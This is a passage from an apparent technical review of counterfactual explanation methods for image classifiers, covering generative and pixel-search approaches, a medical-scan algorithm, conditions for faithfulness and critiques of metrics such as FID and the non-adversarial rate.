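*Counterfactual Training* provides some experimental support for the objection. When the training counterfactuals came from a search inside a generative model, the classifier usually improved less, and its own counterfactuals more often became less realistic. The best results came from a method that searches the original features and is designed to reflect what the classifier has learned.

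Defenders of generative methods can reply that the explanation is still true as long as the original classifier gives the final image the target label, however the image was made. But this doesn't show that every visible change was necessary. ACE partly addresses this by restoring the original image outside the marked region, but the diffusion model still influences what the change looks like inside it.

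They can also reply that some people need realism and others may not. An applicant can't act on advice to become a kind of person who doesn't exist. But someone auditing a medical classifier may want to know that a small, meaningless alteration turns "healthy" into "diseased". Kelly and colleagues have the auditor in mind, and say their method's purpose is to expose such failures. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also cites an argument for putting faithfulness to the model before plausibility.

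Kelly and colleagues' method uses no generator. For a scan that the classifier calls healthy, it does the following:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Find a minimal set of pixels in that scan that is enough for the "diseased" label when the rest is masked.
3. In a small region of the healthy scan, move the pixel values step by step towards the values in that set.
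4. If the label does not change, try a larger region.
5. Once it changes, smooth the edges.

They tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions, and report that the results stayed closer to the originals than those of generative methods. Closeness alone doesn't make a change informative, since attacks stay close too. The method also introduces assumptions, because the similar scan and the shape of the region both influence the result. As printed, the algorithm smooths the image after the last label check, so the final image might not have the new label.

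*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. First, it must be realistic. Second, realistic images very close to it must get the same new label. Third, the change must be perpendicular to the decision boundary. The nearest counterfactual fails the second condition because it lies on the boundary.

The first and third conditions can also conflict. In the two-feature example, only a change along (3, 4) is at right angles to the boundary, and any such change, however small, leaves the line of real applicants. A change that stays on the applicants' line has a cosine of only 0.78 with (3, 4), where 1 would be perfect alignment. Measuring direction only within the set of realistic inputs would remove the conflict, but which features change would then depend partly on the data.

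### What the measures miss

Validity is the easiest property to measure because it only requires checking whether the classifier gives the counterfactual the target label. An ordinary attack that adds invisible noise can score 100% on validity, so a high score does not show that a change explains anything.

For photographs, the usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images as represented by another network. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that counterfactuals share most of their pixels with the originals, which makes their FID look better than it should. They propose comparing counterfactuals made from one half of the dataset with the images in the other half. In the smile experiment, DiME's FID was 2.5 times ACE's, but its score on the corrected measure was only 1.2 times ACE's. Images altered only by invisible noise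 would probably still score well on the corrected measure, since they hardly change.

The implausibility measure in *Counterfactual Training* can score unrealistic points better than real ones. If a class forms a ring, the empty centre averages about 1.27 radii in L1 distance from the class's members, while a point on the ring averages at least 1.6, so the centre scores better than any member. The largest gain in the table was on concentric circles, where this flaw matters most. A second measure, which compares whole distributions, improved by 94% on the same data, so the gain there is probably real.

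The CECAS researchers also had GPT-4o rate the images, and it preferred CECAS in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-4o was told to judge partly whether the changed regions were causally relevant, which CECAS is designed to achieve. These ratings are also weak evidence of faithfulness, because GPT-4o can judge whether a change makes sense but not whether the classifier relies on it.

To measure faithfulness, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses the "non-adversarial rate", the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the answer of a retrained model. The idea is that a change exploiting one network's particular weights should not work on another. But Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial examples made with a large κ often transfer between networks, so such an attack could get a high rate. A change that exploits a real shortcut may also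 transfer if both models learned it from the same data. Checking an explanation against the correct one would avoid these problems, but *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* notes that correct explanations are rarely available.
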